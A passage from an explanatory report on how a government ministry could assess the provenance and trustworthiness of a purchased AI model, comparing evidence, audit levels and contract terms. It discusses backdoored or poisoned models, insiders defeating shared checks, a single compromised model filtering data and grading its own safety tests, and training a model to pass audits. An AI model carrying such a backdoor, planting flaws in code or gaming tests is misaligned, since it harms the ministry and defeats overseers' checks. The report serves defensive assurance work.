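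Some claims will still lack support. Duncan A explains in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has designed its assurance services to turn such claims into stated risks, which the product's users must then manage. Feakins and colleagues add that a named "risk owner" should accept each remaining risk or pay to reduce it. At the ministry, an official would have to sign a statement that nobody knows whether the approved data was clean.

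Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers who have borrowed the method for too often arguing that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the careful decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. An attacker who reads the ministry's case can also aim for its gaps, a problem nuclear engineers mostly don't have.

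### Five kinds of evidence compared

The table rates the evidence available for a model. "Approved poison" means poisoned data that an honest reviewer passed.

| Evidence | Whom the user still trusts | Outsider | One insider | Colluding group | Developer's leadership | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited people and sites | Vetted staff and the vetting agency | Keeps intruders out; misses poisoned web text | Screens out some; misses the rest | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it | High, and excludes many foreign researchers | Established for older chips; no equivalent for frontier models |
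| Manufacturing data (for a model, training logs) | Whoever records and stores the data | Catches tampering that leaves a trace | Sometimes catches unlogged changes | Misses it if the group controls the logs | Misses it if leaders control the logs | Moderate; suppliers resist sharing | Piloted on chips; developers keep similar logs but share little |
| Software provenance (signatures and build records) | Platform administrators and data approvers | Catches a swapped file; misses poisoned web text | Catches a swap after signing; misses approved poison | Misses it if an administrator joins in | Misses it | Low | Available, but few developers use it routinely |
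| Attested or re-run training | For attestation, the chip maker and whoever guards the machines; for a re-run, the auditor | Catches interference with the run; misses poisoned web text | Catches unrecorded changes in the parts checked; misses approved poison | Re-runs can catch a false record; attestation fails if the group can reach the machines | As for a group | Attestation slowed training 10–24% on one server; repeating a tenth of a run costs about a tenth as much | Shown on small models and single servers |
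| Tests of the weights | Testers and their tools; for a closed model, also the supplier | Finds some simple backdoors | The same, unless the insider rehearsed against the tests | The same | The same, but leaders can also restrict testers' access | Low to moderate | Usable on open models; unreliable for secret loyalties |

Only tests of the weights could catch poisoned training data that had been approved, and they often miss it. To catch leaders who lie about a training run, an auditor would have to repeat parts of it on machines the developer doesn't control.

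The ministry can't obtain most of this evidence alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences for AI models sold as online services and found that a customer could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's help.

### Checks that fail together

Five favourable pieces of evidence are less reassuring if one person could have falsified them all. Suppose the signature, the build record, the data inventory, the access log and the log samples shown to an auditor all come from the same training platform. All five could then fail together, in what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, because an administrator with full control of that platform could replace the weights, sign the replacement and write records to match.

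Several checks can provide much less protection if one person can defeat them all. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the five checks misses one attack in five. If they fail independently, all five will miss about one attack in 3,100. But if an administrator who can defeat all five helps with one attack in 100, at least one in 100 will get through, roughly 30 times as many. In this example, the administrator matters far more than the quality of any one check.

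CoSAI says that an attacker who wants to stay hidden must compromise several systems, such as the one that makes the model and the one that issues signing certificates. This protects the ministry only if different people run those systems. A shared tool is just as dangerous, because if one AI model filters the training data, approves code changes and grades the safety tests, a single backdoor in it could defeat all three checks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a similar weakness in a worked safety case, where two claims depended on the same evaluation method.

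The ministry can look for common causes by listing, for each document, who could alter it, which key signed it and which software produced it. Any people, keys or software that keep recurring deserve attention, and the ministry can address them by getting evidence from a source that doesn't depend on them. For example, a cloud company's billing records might show a training run missing from the developer's log, though a short fine-tuning run could be too small to stand out.

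### Showing secret records to an examiner

An outside examiner is another source of independence, but developers have good reasons not to publish their data and code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using monitored company computers. In mergers, a "clean team" reads the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. The developer should also be unable to monitor the auditor's tests, because it could then train the model to pass them.

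Software such as OpenMined's PySyft can protect both sides. It ran in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, inside protected NVIDIA hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The ministry might then receive a single page stating, for example, that the auditor examined 40 post-training datasets, found independent approvers for 34 of them, and tested the weights whose hash is H. The hash matters because a developer keeps many versions of a model, and an audit of its main public product may not apply to the copy made for the ministry. The page should also list everything the auditor asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

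### Grades of audit

"Audited" can mean anything from three weeks of questions to years of inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through its normal interface | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
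| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and data, and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with all models and training data and the right to examine any process | Collusion that defeats the monitoring; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and hardware tests | New ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

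In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the idea, but they are frank about what each level misses.

The levels mainly measure how well an audit would withstand a dishonest company, but the ministry is just as worried about an employee who deceives an honest company. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that a dataset had only one approver, while even an AAL-4 team could miss poisoned data that had been approved. The ministry should also check that the audit covers tampering, because an auditor can give a favourable opinion on misuse or harmful behaviour without examining who could change the training data.

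### Who could examine a developer

The developer's home government can give its examiners security clearances, demand records and check staff lists against intelligence. But it may have too few experts, as the NSA did when it withdrew from the chip programme's standards work. If the ministry is in another country, it would also have to trust the developer's government to report a weakness that the government's own spies might find useful.

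Private auditors may have more technical skill, but the developer usually pays them and can choose a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues want payment that doesn't depend on the company under audit, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an official body that inspects the auditors. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors could find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells accredited AI assessments.

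A team from several allied countries would make it harder for one government to suppress a finding. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may need examiners from more than one country. But export rules could prevent the team's foreign members from seeing the most important records.

Outside examination has begun, though its emphasis is not on provenance. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The terms include a secure on-site environment and a way to settle disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says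 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A ministry could ask to add questions about provenance to such an audit, which would be cheaper than commissioning its own.

### The ministry's decision

Suppose the developer agrees to install the model on the ministry's disconnected servers. It supplies valid signatures made at the end of training and at publication, a signed build record, and an inventory of the 40 post-training datasets, six of which have no named approver. A private firm has completed an AAL-2 audit and found no hidden behaviour.

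The ministry can be confident that it has the weights the developer released. It can also be confident about which model answers its requests, because it runs the model and controls the settings. The agreed tests found nothing, but that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

Two other claims have partial support. The auditor used one employee's credentials to try to get a marked file into a training run and failed, but nobody tried this with a cloud administrator's credentials. The build record links the code and data to the weights, but nobody repeated any of the training to check it, so the ministry is trusting the people who run the recording platform.

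The ministry would mostly have to take the remaining claims on trust. The developer hasn't shown that only approved data entered post-training, because the approvals for six datasets are missing. It matched its own employees against vetting records, but the labelling firms only promised that they check their workers. Tests against a few likely candidates support its statement that no excluded developer's model was used to train this one. The ministry should ask about the six datasets before going further. Somebody may have forgotten to log the approvals, but an approval written up afterwards is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time.

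If the answer is satisfactory, the ministry could reasonably use the model to review public code, such as the open-source libraries its systems depend on. Other people review that code too, and it contains none of the ministry's naming conventions, so a backdoor tied to them would probably stay dormant. A compromised model that only reviews code can only overlook flaws that someone else has created. A missed flaw would do little harm as long as the ministry kept its existing checks, but it could do a lot if the ministry had dismissed its human reviewers because the model seemed reliable.

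The same evidence doesn't justify letting the model write code for weapons. A model that writes code can itself create the flaw, in secret software that few people will inspect and that may stay in service for decades. That software is also full of the names an attacker would choose as a trigger. Suppose the remaining chance of a harmful backdoor is 0.3% in both cases. If the backdoor would cost $1 million in public code and $10 billion in a weapon, the expected losses are $3,000 and $30 million. The amounts are invented, but they show why the ministry can accept that chance in public code and refuse it in a weapon.

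Better evidence might change the refusal. The ministry could ask for a full re-run of post-training, the missing vetting records and an audit of the cloud operators. It could also limit what a compromised model can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend isolating such models, restricting them to narrow tasks and monitoring their output. They also suggest buying from several developers and using the models to check each other's work. Using several developers helps less if they share a labelling firm or trained on the same poisoned web pages. Even with all these measures, cleared engineers who understand the weapon should review every line the model writes, and the ministry should use the model only if those engineers have time for that review.

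### When the model changes

All of this evidence concerns one version. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a testing tool that engineers had validated on an earlier version of a system. Once the requirements changed, that validation was worth nothing for the changed parts unless the engineers knew more about how the tool worked. For the ministry, the amount of new work depends on what the developer changed:

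- If only the standing instructions, filters or connected tools change, the weights keep their hash. The ministry should record the new settings and repeat its tests of the model's behaviour.
- After further post-training, it needs new signatures, a new build record and an examination of the added data. It also has to repeat every test of the weights, because a small update can carry a backdoor.
- A new base model requires almost a new case. Evidence about vetting and access rules may still apply if the same people and systems produced it.

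Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings continuously. An approval should lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions changes, but there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count. The ministry can avoid having to decide this by making its approval lapse when any hash on an agreed list changes, though it would then have to recheck some harmless fixes.

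The ministry's contract has to leave time to check each new version. The GSA's draft clause provided for 30 days' notice of a new model, but an AAL-2 audit takes months. The ministry should therefore have the right to keep the approved version, with support, until the new one passes, though this will often leave it at least one version behind. Urgent security fixes need a separate rule, such as allowing the updated model to review public code while the other checks continue.

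Each notice should list the changed datasets, code, settings and suppliers, with hashes. The developer should keep its training logs and checkpoints for as long as software written or reviewed with the model stays in service. The same duties have to bind the labelling firms and cloud operators, or the auditor will have no right to enter the places where the evidence is weakest. The ministry should keep its own record of which model version wrote or reviewed each piece of code, so that it knows which code to check again if somebody discovers a backdoor three years later.
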